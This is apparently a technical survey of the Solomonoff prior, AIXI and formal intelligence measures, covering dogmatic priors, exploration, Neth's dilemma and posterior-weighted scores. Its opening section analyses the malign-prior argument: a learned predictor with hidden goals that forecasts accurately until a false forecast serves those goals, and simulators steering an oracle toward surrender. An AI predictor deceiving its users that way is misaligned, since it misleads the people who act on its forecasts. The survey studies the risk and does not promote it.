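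The time limit rules out simulated universes, including, as another reader noted, a full simulation of our own from the true laws of physics. Many shortcuts remain, and some may be programs that search for good methods of prediction. A search could find a method with goals of its own, which predicts well until a false forecast would serve those goals. Xu describes an argument by Evan Hubinger that favouring fast programs doesn't exclude such a method, because a program that is fast overall may still find and run something slower inside it. The bound on total loss doesn't exclude it either, because the bound allows a few errors, even at moments when they do harm.

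### If nobody uses the prior

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that no scientist or AI system could use the Solomonoff prior. Brute force would fall far short. If every atom in the observable universe tested one program per Planck time for 10^110 years, they would test about 2^800 programs. That covers programs up to roughly 800 bits long, but both programs in the table are longer than 16,000 bits. Xu accepts that the argument may not matter in the real world because nobody could use the prior, and Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

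If people everywhere decline to use the prior for important decisions, the simulators also lose their motive to manipulate it. nostalgebraist adds that the simulators may have reason not to manipulate it even if people do use it. Simulators who want to know which program they live in could be manipulated in the same way, so if they reason that others will act as they do, they do better by leaving the prior alone.

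David Matolcsi's November 2024 restatement, the most-commented post since 2022 on LessWrong's list, makes the argument without the prior. In his story, people deciding whether to fight an alien civilization or give in to its demands consult an oracle, a machine that honestly predicts what will be observed. They ask it whether their president will approve of the decision ten years later. The oracle reasons that simulations of such moments probably outnumber real ones, because simulating only the oracle and its inputs takes little compute. It then works out what the simulators probably want. If their values are closer to the aliens' than to ours, they will arrange for the president to approve of surrender, so the oracle predicts that surrender will turn out better.

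This version of the argument relies on the number of simulations, where the original relied on short programs, so the objections about uncomputability and output rules don't apply. It instead assumes that people would hand an important decision to a machine that reports probabilities for its own future observations. Those probabilities can differ greatly from anyone else's. A farmer on the border, for example, has much less reason to suspect being in a simulation, because a simulation of the machine that takes little compute wouldn't include any farmers.

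Matolcsi's remedy is to weight each case by how much depends on it. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one affects a trillion times as much as each simulated one. The weighting then favours acting as if the decision is real by a million to one, even though it is almost certainly simulated.

### Telling the predictor that it is a predictor

In the original argument, the simulators have an advantage because it takes bits to specify where the predictor is and how to read its data. The Solomonoff prior favors a camera over a dust cloud or the middle of a star as the source of a data stream only if the camera takes fewer bits to describe. The simulators assume from the start that they are looking for a predictor with an important decision to make. Wyeth traces the problem to this difference, arguing that Solomonoff induction assigns low probability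 to running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and that simulators would explain why it is in that situation.

Building this into the prior would remove the surprise. In the table, the honest program would then need 100 bits instead of 465 to find the predictor, the same as the simulators' program. Its total would fall to 16,300 bits, still 62 more than the simulators' program. If the prior also included how a predictor's data are read from its hardware, the honest program would save the other 200 bits, for a total of 16,100. The simulators' program would then need 138 bits more than the honest program, to specify the simulators' universe and their decision to act, and the honest program would have more than 10^41 times the weight.

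Someone could write such a program directly, without changing the prior. It would search through universes for important predictors and print their data, and no one inside it would have a reason to deviate. Christiano and Cohen disagree about whether the code for that search would be longer than the code for a simple universe whose inhabitants carry it out. Nobody has written either program, so both lengths are unknown.

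More data from our universe won't distinguish the simulators' program from the honest one, because both programs reproduce any evidence that a computer is making the forecasts equally well. The assumption that a computer is making them can favor the honest program only if it is built into the predictor's starting weights.

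## Does enough data make up for a bad starting prior?

Enough data mostly makes up for a bad starting prior when the goal is prediction. If a translator program of c bits lets one universal machine imitate another, swapping the machines adds at most about c bits to the predictor's total log loss, however long the data run. With probability 1, the forecasts from the two machines also approach each other as the data grow, although Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of such predictors there are exceptional sequences on which they never agree.

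Unlike a predictor's data, an agent's data depend on its actions. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter showed that changing the universal Turing machine that defines the prior can therefore change AIXI's behaviour completely, and that more data won't necessarily correct this.

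### A trap that an obedient agent can't detect

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, and define a new environment ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever. A program can simulate ν, so ν already had some weight in the prior. The new prior gives it far more:

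ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Here ε is a small number, such as 0.01. The new prior is still universal, because the ξ inside it gives every environment some weight. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

Let h be a history in which the agent has always obeyed π. Then ν(h) = ξ(h), so the update multiplies both weights by the same number, and the trap's share of the posterior is

½ · ν(h) / (½ · ν(h) + (ε/2) · ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

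With ε = 0.01, that share is 99% at the start and still 99% after a trillion observations.

Leike and Hutter discount later rewards and scale the total so that a policy's value lies between 0 and 1. Departing from π has a value of 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI with this prior therefore follows π as long as the expected value of following π is greater than ε.

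Suppose the environment is the guessing game with two fair coins, and π is the policy of always guessing 2 heads. After a few thousand rounds, AIXI has learned that one head comes up half the time and that guessing 2 pays a quarter of the time. With an ordinary prior, it would switch to guessing 1 and double its income. With the dogmatic prior, it expects 0.25 from guessing 2 and at most 0.01 from guessing 1, so it keeps guessing 2. Its forecasts of the coins are accurate. A single normal payment after guessing 1 would refute ν and add about 7 bits of log loss, but AIXI never guesses 1.

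Leike and Hutter also describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets every third bit right and the others wrong, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does the same, and guessing by coin flip would do better.

The construction depends on mistakes that an agent can't undo. Suppose the prior contains only environments with finitely many states, where the agent sees the current state and can always reach any other. Then a Bayesian agent's performance approaches the best possible as it looks further ahead. In our world, agents can die and equipment can break, so an evaluator can't assume that an agent can always recover.

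### What happens to the intelligence score

Υ is a policy's expected reward in the mixture, so changing the mixture changes the score. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents on simple machines. Leike and Hutter proved that the effect can be as large as the scale allows if the choice of machine is unrestricted.

Suppose an evaluator fixes the universal machine that defines the score. An agent that minimizes its reward gets the lowest possible score. A computable policy can get as close to that score as we like if it stores enough of the minimizer's first moves, because discounting makes the effect of later moves negligible. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow that policy. So an AIXI built on some other universal machine scores almost as badly as possible.

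The evaluator can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Let a be AIXI's first action. In one simple environment, a leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the measure uses a universal prior that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, every policy that starts with a, including AIXI, scores at most 0.001, and every other policy scores at least 0.999.

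By a similar argument, any computable policy scores within ε of the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

For an agent that cares only about its first m steps, there is even a machine on which every policy does equally well. Suppose the agent has two buttons. The machine reads m random bits from its program, one for each step, and swaps the buttons whenever the bit is 1. The environment then receives random button presses whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected reward.

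Nobody has proposed using such machines, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Their results are also consistent with AIXI having the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, because AIXI and the score normally use the same prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound of the score, but limits the claim to expected reward "under this prior". However, an evaluator who wants to compare real agents now has to say what makes a machine acceptable.

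One modest requirement is symmetry. Leike and Hutter mention a proposal by Legg and Joel Veness to choose a prior under which a policy of random actions scores exactly ½. One way is to give every environment the same weight as its reversed twin, which gives a reward of 1 − r wherever the original gives r. Any policy that ignores its rewards then acts the same way in both twins and averages ½ over the pair, so doing nothing can no longer score near the top. A symmetric prior can still be rigged to favour a policy that reacts to its rewards, because the first reward can reveal which twin the agent is in, and each twin can then reward whatever that policy does next.

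### Updating both scores on one record

Data from our universe can undo some kinds of rigging. Hibbard's machine gave half the weight to chess, and one observation that doesn't belong in a game of chess would reduce that weight to zero. The dogmatic trap ν is harder to remove because it makes the same predictions as ξ about everything an obedient agent will see.

A record made by telescopes contains none of the agent's actions, so it doesn't affect the trap's share. A library full of accounts of people who guessed 1 and got paid doesn't affect it either, because the trap gives those accounts the same probability as ξ does. The trap differs from ξ only in what follows when *this* agent guesses 1. AIXI has a similar problem with the anvil, since other people's deaths are not events in its own stream.

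If the record shows that the agent itself departed from π and then received a normal reward, ν is refuted. But another trap matches the agent's recorded actions up to today and requires it to follow π from tomorrow, and some universal machine gives that trap 99% of the weight.

More generally, for any record D and any universal prior ρ, there is a machine that puts almost all of its weight on printing D and then continuing as ρ would. After the update on D, its forecasts are almost exactly those of ρ. So if someone can choose the machines after seeing the record, updating two scores on that record doesn't limit how far apart they can be. Sterkenburg makes the related point that the order of choice matters. If two machines are fixed first, the complexities per bit that they assign to a growing sequence converge. But if the sequence is fixed first, as it is for an evaluator who already has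 a record, two machines chosen afterwards can differ by any amount.

Even if the machines are fixed in advance, their posteriors can disagree widely. Suppose that each of two machines can imitate the other with a translator of 100 bits. Each prior then gives any data at least 2^−100 times the probability the other does. A posterior probability is a ratio of two such numbers, M(Dy) / M(D), so the two posteriors for a future y can differ by a factor of up to 2^200, however long the record D is. The bound on a predictor's total loss still forces the two sets of forecasts to agree most of the time, but it applies only to forecasts that get tested. It doesn't cover the expected results of actions that nobody takes.

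### Making the agent explore

AIXI can stop exploring even under an ordinary prior, because at some point a Bayesian agent expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain from what it learns. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Laurent Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of ½ that this switch never happens and ¼ that it has already happened, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the second button once at the start is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the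 probability that the switch never happens rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stays with the safe button and never finds out if the second button switches to 1 at step 5,000.

Several agents avoid this by exploring more than expected reward alone would justify. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp normally acts as AIXI does, but, as *AIXIjs* (2017) explains, it also keeps calculating how much information it could expect from the most informative course of action. When that amount exceeds a threshold, which gradually falls towards zero, it follows that course for a while. In the guessing game with the dogmatic prior, a guess of 1 would settle whether ν is true. Because the trap has a probability of 99%, the guess yields about 0.08 bits of information on average, and BayesExp makes it once the threshold is low enough. Another such agent uses Thompson sampling. It draws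 one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a time as if that environment were real, and then draws again.

The average gap between either agent's value and the best value still available to it shrinks to zero in every computable environment. This holds whichever universal machine defines the prior, so exploration lets data make up for a bad prior in the long run.

Leike and Hutter observe that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for any agent with such a guarantee. For any course of action and any situation that keeps coming up, some computable environment matches the real one until the agent has tried that action there once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This is the dogmatic trap with a reward in place of the punishment. An agent that must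 do well in every computable environment can never rule out this possibility, so it has to keep trying everything. If one of those actions has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that unless such an agent can get near-maximal reward forever, it will with probability 1 either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. In the real world, they say, losing that ability would mean losing most others too. They think AIXI's decision to stop exploring may be reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, and was bothered that he could never safely find out.

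The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with the best it can still achieve from its current situation. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) acknowledges that an agent in a trap where all actions are equally bad is acting optimally by this standard.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. Mentee needs a mentor who knows which actions to avoid in this particular world, and the universal prior cannot provide that knowledge.

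More data does not correct a bad prior's effect on the intelligence score Υ, because Υ counts reward from the first step. On a machine where the first action determines all the reward, nothing the agent learns later can change its score.

### Is there a natural machine?

If exploration is too dangerous, the remaining option is to choose a good machine at the start. One suggestion is to accept only machines that a short program can translate to and from an agreed reference machine. This excludes the machine that makes all policies tie over m steps, since every program on it is longer than m bits, but it doesn't reliably exclude dogmatic machines. For a machine that is dogmatic about a policy π, the translator takes about −log₂ ε bits in one direction (7 for ε = 0.01) and a fixed number of bits plus the complexity of π and ε in the other. The test would therefore probably exclude a machine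 that is dogmatic about a policy with a billion parameters, but could accept one that is dogmatic about doing nothing. As Leike and Hutter note, someone also has to choose the reference machine.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to do without a reference machine, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. For example, given a string s of a million coin flips, a bad machine could print s when its program is the single bit 0, and run the rest of the program on an ordinary machine when the first bit is 1. The bad machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one.

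We can turn this into numbers by feeding a universal machine random bits, one at a time. After each bit, it processes the rest of its input as some machine would, perhaps a different one from before. The bits therefore produce a random walk from machine to machine, which we restrict to machines that are still universal. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it began, those shares would be natural weights. The bad machine would get very little weight, because the walk rarely reaches it.

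Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an endless series of universal machines in which machine number i reads i bits and then becomes machine number i + 1, unless all the bits are zeros, in which case it returns to an ordinary machine. A walk that starts at the first machine stays in the series forever with probability at least

(1 − ½)(1 − ¼)(1 − ⅛) … ≈ 0.29

so it may never come back. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine spends most of its effort on imitating a slightly modified copy of itself.

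Some smaller sets of machines have stable shares, but Müller shows that no such set can be uniquely natural, because relabeling all the outputs by any computable one-to-one rule gives another set with the same properties. For example, a description of the particles in a box of gas could be relabeled to list the velocities first instead of the positions. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail for this reason.

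Averaging over machines doesn't solve the problem either. A weighted average of all the machines' priors is itself the prior of a single machine, and Young also proves that any universal machine's prior can be written as such an average. A class of natural machines would therefore have to restrict the weights as well.

Müller's argument applies to someone who knows nothing about what the strings stand for. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing how to encode other machines as programs, and that it is easier to argue for a natural encoding than for a natural machine. Such an argument will probably rely on what the data describe and how people usually write them down. That is knowledge about our world, so the argument can't show that the choice is independent of experience.

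*Realism about the external world* (2026) instead treats a theory built on the prior as predicting only what is the same on every universal machine. This suits statements about long-run prediction, but applying it to Υ would leave no ranking of agents. Leike and Hutter proved that if one policy does better than another in some environment, there is a computable environment in which it does worse. A prior that puts nearly all its weight on the second environment reverses the ranking.

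### Neth's dilemma

The results so far concern exact priors, which nobody can compute. When critics call the Solomonoff prior arbitrary, its defenders usually reply that forecasts made with different machines converge. Critics also object that the prior is uncomputable, and defenders reply that one can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Sven Neth argues that these two replies don't work together.

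The conflict comes from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, he showed how to construct a sequence that defeats it. The next bit is a 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and a 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. If the predictor treats every bit as a fair coin, the sequence is 0000 and so on forever, which almost any other predictor would soon learn.

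Two computable approximations can therefore rule out different sequences. When they do, the convergence theorem doesn't apply, because it requires both to give zero probability to the same events. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that a second prior rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two approaching complete disagreement as both are updated on the same data. This can happen with approximations based on two different machines, or with two ways of approximating the prior of one machine.

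One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. That would restore convergence, but it requires assuming more about the world than that it is computable, and the Solomonoff prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. An anonymous referee suggested instead that a person could hold the exact prior and use approximations only for calculation. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it cannot compute.

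The dilemma shows only that convergence isn't guaranteed. The approximations people would use may still converge. The probability of lasting disagreement has to be above zero, but it could be tiny. Nature has no obvious reason to produce Putnam's sequence, which is built from the predictor's own program, although an opponent who had read the program might produce it.

Sterkenburg agrees with Neth and goes further. The Solomonoff prior is meant to avoid Putnam's argument by including processes that a computer can only approximate from below, a class large enough to contain its own mixture. But the prior's forecasts are ratios, and they fall outside that class. Moving to a larger class doesn't help, because the same kind of argument applies at every level. The thesis *Universal prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) had already concluded that the prior's definition fails as a universal prediction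 method because of Putnam's argument.

Anyone who uses an approximation also has to decide when to stop calculating and issue a forecast. A computer must be able to follow the stopping rule, or no computer could carry out the approximation. The result is therefore an ordinary computable predictor, and for any such predictor there is some computable sequence that it predicts badly.

Sterkenburg also argues that the advice to approximate the Solomonoff prior gives almost no guidance. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that runs that predictor first. The predictor then counts as an approximation of that machine's Solomonoff prior if the limit on computing time is small enough. Occam's razor doesn't narrow the choice, because the proof of convergence uses only the fact that the mixture gives every process some weight.

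Young thinks the hierarchical predictor may suggest ways to learn approximations from data, but concedes that its learning is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's, so the suggestions may be equally impractical.

Sterkenburg recommends accepting that every usable predictor has a bias and thinking hard about which bias to adopt. Data from our universe are an obvious source of reasons to prefer one bias to another, but those reasons are much better for predictions about actions that somebody has tried than for predictions about actions that nobody has.

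## What does an intelligence measure become when it uses the posterior?

Posterior intelligence, Υ_D, is Legg and Hutter's score, Υ, with each environment's prior weight replaced by its posterior weight given the record D. In *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, Altair suggests what amounts to this replacement but leaves open whether the agent has also seen the record.

If it has, the score should count only what the agent earns from now on:

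informed score: Υ_D(π) = Σ w(μ | D) · V(π, μ | D)

Here V(π, μ | D) is the expected reward of policy π in environment μ after the history D. This version suits a system that has already studied the scientific literature.

If the agent hasn't seen the record, it starts with an empty history, in environments that the evaluator has reweighted:

blank-start score: Υ_D(π) = Σ w(μ | D) · V(π, μ)

This version suits a learning algorithm that has had no training yet.

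### AIXI with and without the record

No policy has a higher informed score than AIXI with the same prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter call a policy optimal only if no other policy has a higher expected reward after any history, including histories the policy itself would never produce. D is one of those histories. AIXI is optimal in this sense for the mixture ξ, and the weighted sum in the informed score is the expected reward in ξ after D.

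The result requires the agent and the evaluator to use the same universal machine, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out for the original measure. D must also be a history, with an action before each observation. A star catalogue contains no actions, so the evaluator would have to show it to the agent in rounds where the agent's actions have no effect.

Because Legg and Hutter limit total reward, an informed score on the original scale would also depend on how quickly each environment pays out. In the guessing game that pays 2^−k dollars in round k, for example, less than a millionth of a dollar is left after 20 rounds. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by rescaling the reward that remains after each history.

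The earlier example with five hypotheses and the record 01010101 shows how the update affects a ranking. Suppose an agent guesses each bit before it appears, and its value is the share of guesses it gets right in the long run. Dividing the prior weights by their total puts them on the same scale as the posterior weights.

| Hypothesis | Prior share | Posterior share | "Always 0" | "Alternate 0 and 1" |
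|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all zeros | 64/121 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| B, alternating | 32/121 | 512/529 | ½ | 1 |
| C, Thue-Morse | 8/121 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| D*, switches to ones | 1/121 | 16/529 | 0 | ½ |
| E, fair coin | 16/121 | 1/529 | ½ | ½ |

Under the prior, the policy "always 0" scores 0.760 and "alternate 0 and 1" scores 0.632. Under the posterior they score 0.485 and 0.984, so the ranking reverses. About 70% of the score of "always 0" under the prior came from hypothesis A, which the second bit of the record refuted.

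Neither policy learns anything, so it makes no difference to them whether they have read the record. It does matter to a learner that starts with the five prior weights, updates them after each bit and guesses whichever bit is more probable. This is AIXI in miniature. In the long run it scores 0.934 under the prior and 0.999 under the posterior, because a few early mistakes don't affect a long-run average. But they do affect a score based on only eight guesses:

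| Policy | Prior weights, blank start | Informed score | Blank-start score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.764 | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 0.636 | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| Learner | 0.883 | 0.995 | 0.874 |

The learner has the highest informed score, but from a blank start it scores lower than a policy that learns nothing. The learner's prior favours "all zeros", so it wrongly guesses 0 for the second bit.

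One wrong guess may lose only a little reward, but in other cases it loses all of it. Suppose there are two doors, and the agent's first choice settles all its future reward. In the first world, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0. In the second world, the rewards are swapped. The prior gives the first world 90% of the weight, but the evaluator knows from people who tried the doors that the second world is the real one. AIXI with a blank start goes left, so its blank-start score is 0, while a policy that always goes right scores 1. If AIXI has seen the same evidence as the evaluator, it goes right and also scores 1.

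An AIXI that starts with the posterior as its prior gets the highest blank-start score. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that, if the agent has a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy gets the highest score under some set of weights. A high blank-start score is therefore meaningful only to the extent that evidence supports the weights.

The blank-start score in the table is also flawed because the surviving environments begin by printing the record again. The policy "alternate 0 and 1" gets full marks for eight bits that the evaluator already knew, and so would a policy with a stored copy of them. A fairer test gives the agent a new stream from the same universe. The evaluator could supply the laws of physics as an extra input when measuring each environment's complexity, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends for theories that we know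 or strongly suspect to be correct. A stored copy of the old data would then help an agent only if it was informative about the new stream.

### Bounded optimality

Neither version of Υ_D accounts for how much computing an agent does, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the original measure doesn't either. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that a real machine built to maximize Legg and Hutter's score would compute forever and never act.

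They start their own measure from bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell introduced in 1995. It fixes the computer, then looks for the best program the computer can run. In each round the program runs for a set time, such as 0.01 seconds. If it has no action ready, the computer takes a default action and the program continues in the next round. The program's score is its average utility over a set of environments, weighted by probabilities that the evaluator supplies.

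Suppose a robot has half a second to catch a ball. A program that needs three seconds to calculate a perfect catch scores 0, because the ball lands before it finishes, while a crude rule that catches half the balls scores ½. AIXI would not have this problem, because it has unlimited time for each action. Finding the best program may be uncomputable, but the computer can run that program.

### Orseau and Ring's embedded agents

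Orseau and Ring first combine this idea with Legg and Hutter's. They give the agent a fixed number of computing steps per round and a fixed amount of memory for both its code and its data. In each round the current program receives the latest observation and outputs an action and the program to run in the next round. The agent can therefore rewrite itself, and it must store anything it will need later in the new program.

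The probabilities of the observations come from a distribution ρ. Because nobody is certain what the true environment is, Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal distribution "biased with all the knowledge we can". The posterior fits that description. Orseau and Ring would also accept a single accurate model of the real world, though they say it is arguably unrealistic to expect one.

In the next setting, the environment can change the agent. The current program only proposes a successor, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. Engineers, who are part of the environment, might install a better version, or a fire might destroy the agent's memory. AIXI cannot predict such changes to itself even in principle. When the environment has access to the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run, because for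 any given agent, some environment detects its code and gives it no reward while giving every other agent the maximum.

At this stage an imaginary computer outside the world still runs the program. In the final version the world runs it, as the physical world runs every real computer. Let π_t be the contents of the agent's memory at time t. Then

V(π₁ … π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁ … π_{t−1}) · [d_t · u(π₁ … π_t) + V(π₁ … π_t)]

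The sum covers everything the memory could contain next. The utility u is between 0 and 1, and the weights d_t determine how much each moment counts. The score of a starting program π₁ is V(π₁). The formula has no separate actions or observations, because everything passing between agent and world is a change in the shared memory. It also needs no limit on computing time, because the world determines how much computing is done. The only remaining limit is the length of the starting program, which Orseau and Ring interpret as the number of bits programmers are willing to write.

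They illustrate this with the Game of Life. The starting program is a small square of cells, and one pattern inside it is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders arrive from outside and can destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. If the square is large enough, the agent may need to detect gliders and react to them. The agent might also drift away from its original cells, and eventually there may be no clear boundary between it and its surroundings.

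With a well-informed ρ, this is a form of blank-start score. The programmers' knowledge determines the weights, but the agent starts with only the knowledge they put into its program. To find the best program, they have to divide its limited length between facts about our world and methods for learning more. A very short program might have room for "alternate 0 and 1" but not for a learning method.

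The measure also handles the anvil problem, in which AIXI drops an anvil on its own head. If ρ reflects what we know about anvils and computers, a program that drops an anvil on the computer running it gets a low score, even if the program predicts that nothing bad will happen.

Orseau and Ring admit that they know too little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. The posterior would supply that knowledge if anyone could calculate it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also treats the environment as a computer that simulates the agent, and uses it as the reference machine for measuring complexity. The world then determines the reference machine, but an evaluator would need to know which machine that is before measuring complexity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists requirements for a Bayesian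 theory that works where AIXI fails because the agent is part of its world. One requirement is that the policies under consideration include agents that reason as the theory describes.

### Conditioning on a model of physics

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a LessWrong post, objects that Orseau and Ring's framework is too general without a constraint on ρ, and proposes one that is very close to the posterior.

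The evaluator writes down a tentative model of how the universe behaves and chooses a learning time t. In the simplest version, the model only specifies which changes of state are possible. The evaluator takes the Solomonoff prior over complete histories of the universe and keeps only the histories that obey the model for the first t steps. The post's author describes the result in the comments as essentially the Solomonoff prior after a period of observations that fit the model. A larger t represents more evidence for the model.

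So the update uses an imaginary record, which avoids having to arrange all our real data in a single string. But the evaluator first has to work out the laws from the data, and any mistake in the model affects the score as if it had been observed.

Two universal machines' posteriors can disagree widely however long the record is. The author's expectation that the choice of machine will matter less as the model becomes more complex is therefore too optimistic as a general claim.

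In this proposal the agent is a part of the universe at time t, such as the contents of one computer's memory. A program's score is the expected utility given that the memory contains that program. If "given that" means ordinary conditioning, a program can score well just because its presence is evidence of a good world. For example, if people write a certain program only in rich and peaceful worlds, finding it in a computer is evidence of such a world, so the program scores well even if it did nothing to bring about the wealth or peace.

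The alternative is to imagine that the program appears in the memory by a miracle, without changing the past. This removes the undeserved credit but goes wrong when the past includes an accurate prediction of what the agent will do. Suppose another agent has predicted whether ours will take one box or two, and has filled the boxes accordingly. The miracle version always favours taking both boxes, because their contents no longer depend on the choice, even if agents that take only one usually get more. The post suggests a third approach, based on what a predictor with limited computing time would learn from being told the program. It defines a best agent but no score for the others, and the author hasn't shown that a best agent always exists.

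### Separate weights for goals

Telescope records can reveal a lot about physics, but not what an agent will be rewarded for. Updating on them therefore can't distinguish two environments that differ only in their later rewards. Υ_D evaluates the agent in our physics but still averages over arbitrary tasks there, with more weight on those that are simple to program.

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, separates the two with a measure called pragmatic general intelligence. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates it in a form that we can write as

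Π(π) = Σ w(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T)

Here w can be any prior over environments, and γ gives the weight of goal g in environment μ. The agent receives its goal as an input. The factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge that goal over a period of length T, and 0 otherwise. For example, it makes sense to judge a harvest over a season but not over a minute. If w is set to the posterior weights, the measure becomes a version of Υ_D in which the evaluator also has to specify the goals.

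The choice of γ can matter as much as the record. In the eight-bit example, if the goals of guessing right and guessing wrong get equal weight, "always 0" and "alternate 0 and 1" both score exactly ½, before and after the update. A policy that alternates when the goal is to guess right, and makes the opposite guesses when the goal is to guess wrong, keeps the posterior score of 0.984.

An evaluator could choose γ by asking which goals people set. *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) proposes judging how simple something is by how easily a community of agents with bodies can communicate it. Stacking the red blocks is then a simple goal, even if a program that defines "red" and "block" from raw camera data is long, because one agent can demonstrate it to another.

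Goertzel's "efficient" version divides the reward by the computing resources the agent used to earn it. This can favour policies that use very little computing. Suppose "always 0" uses 1 unit of computing and the learner uses 100. Their long-run posterior scores of 0.485 and 0.999 become 0.485 and about 0.010, so the worse guesser scores much higher. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* also suggests keeping resource use as a separate quantity and examining the trade-offs, which avoids this problem.

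It also measures breadth separately, by the entropy of how an agent's success is spread over combinations of environment, goal and period. An agent that does equally well in eight equally weighted combinations has a breadth of 3 bits, and one that succeeds in only one has a breadth of 0. This would be useful alongside Υ_D, because the update reduces the variety of environments, so a specialist in our world can get a high score. The breadth figure would show how specialized the agent is, but it has to be read with the score, because an agent that does equally badly in all eight combinations also has a breadth of 3 bits.

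*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum over all environments with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight and a score from 0 to 1. This makes the measure easy to calculate, but the evaluator then has to use everything they know about the world to choose the tasks and weights.

### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues responded to the complaint that random programs rarely contain other agents by proposing a distribution that changes which agents are present but not the physics. They draw a base environment μ with probability 2^−K(μ), then draw m agents independently, each also with probability 2^−K. All the agents have the same senses and possible actions, so they can differ only in behaviour.

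Then they let the world run. At each step, an agent with average reward R, on a scale from −1 to 1, dies with probability

d(R) = δ · (1 − R)/2 + ε

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent with an average reward of 1 has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one with an average of −1 has an 11% chance. New agents replace the dead ones. With a small probability at each step, a new environment also replaces the old one while the agents stay, which favours agents that can adapt over those that suit only one environment. After i steps, the probability of a world is

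p_i(μ, π₁ … π_m) = 2^(−K(μ)) · q_i(π₁) · … · q_i(π_m)

where q_i(π) is the probability of finding agent π in the population at that point. To score an agent, an evaluator would put it in worlds drawn from this distribution. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare a low i to the Precambrian, when a mammal was far less likely than it is today.

How much this favours capable agents depends on where the replacements come from. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow two options. One is to draw every replacement from the original distribution 2^−K. If each agent's death rate stayed constant, its long-run share of the population would be proportional to its original weight times its average lifespan. With the numbers above, lifespans differ by a factor of at most 11, so a capable agent with a 1,000-bit program would remain about as rare as before.

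The other option is to draw replacements from the current distribution q_i, which works like reproduction. An agent with a 1% death rate in a population that averages 6% then increases its share by about 5% per step. Starting from 2^−1000, it would take roughly 14,000 steps to become common. This option therefore fits the idea of evolution much better, though competition between agents would make the real growth less regular.

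The Darwin-Wallace distribution reflects one general fact about our world, that intelligent agents live among others that have survived, but unlike Υ_D it contains no data from our universe. An evaluator could combine the two by using posterior weights for the base environments. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that their distribution is uncomputable and leaves many choices open, including the number of agents, the number of steps and the death rule. As a practical substitute, they propose a series of tests in which agents that do well at one level become part of the environment at the next. Because a capable agent might fail at a low level by bad luck, they would let agents enter again at a higher level.

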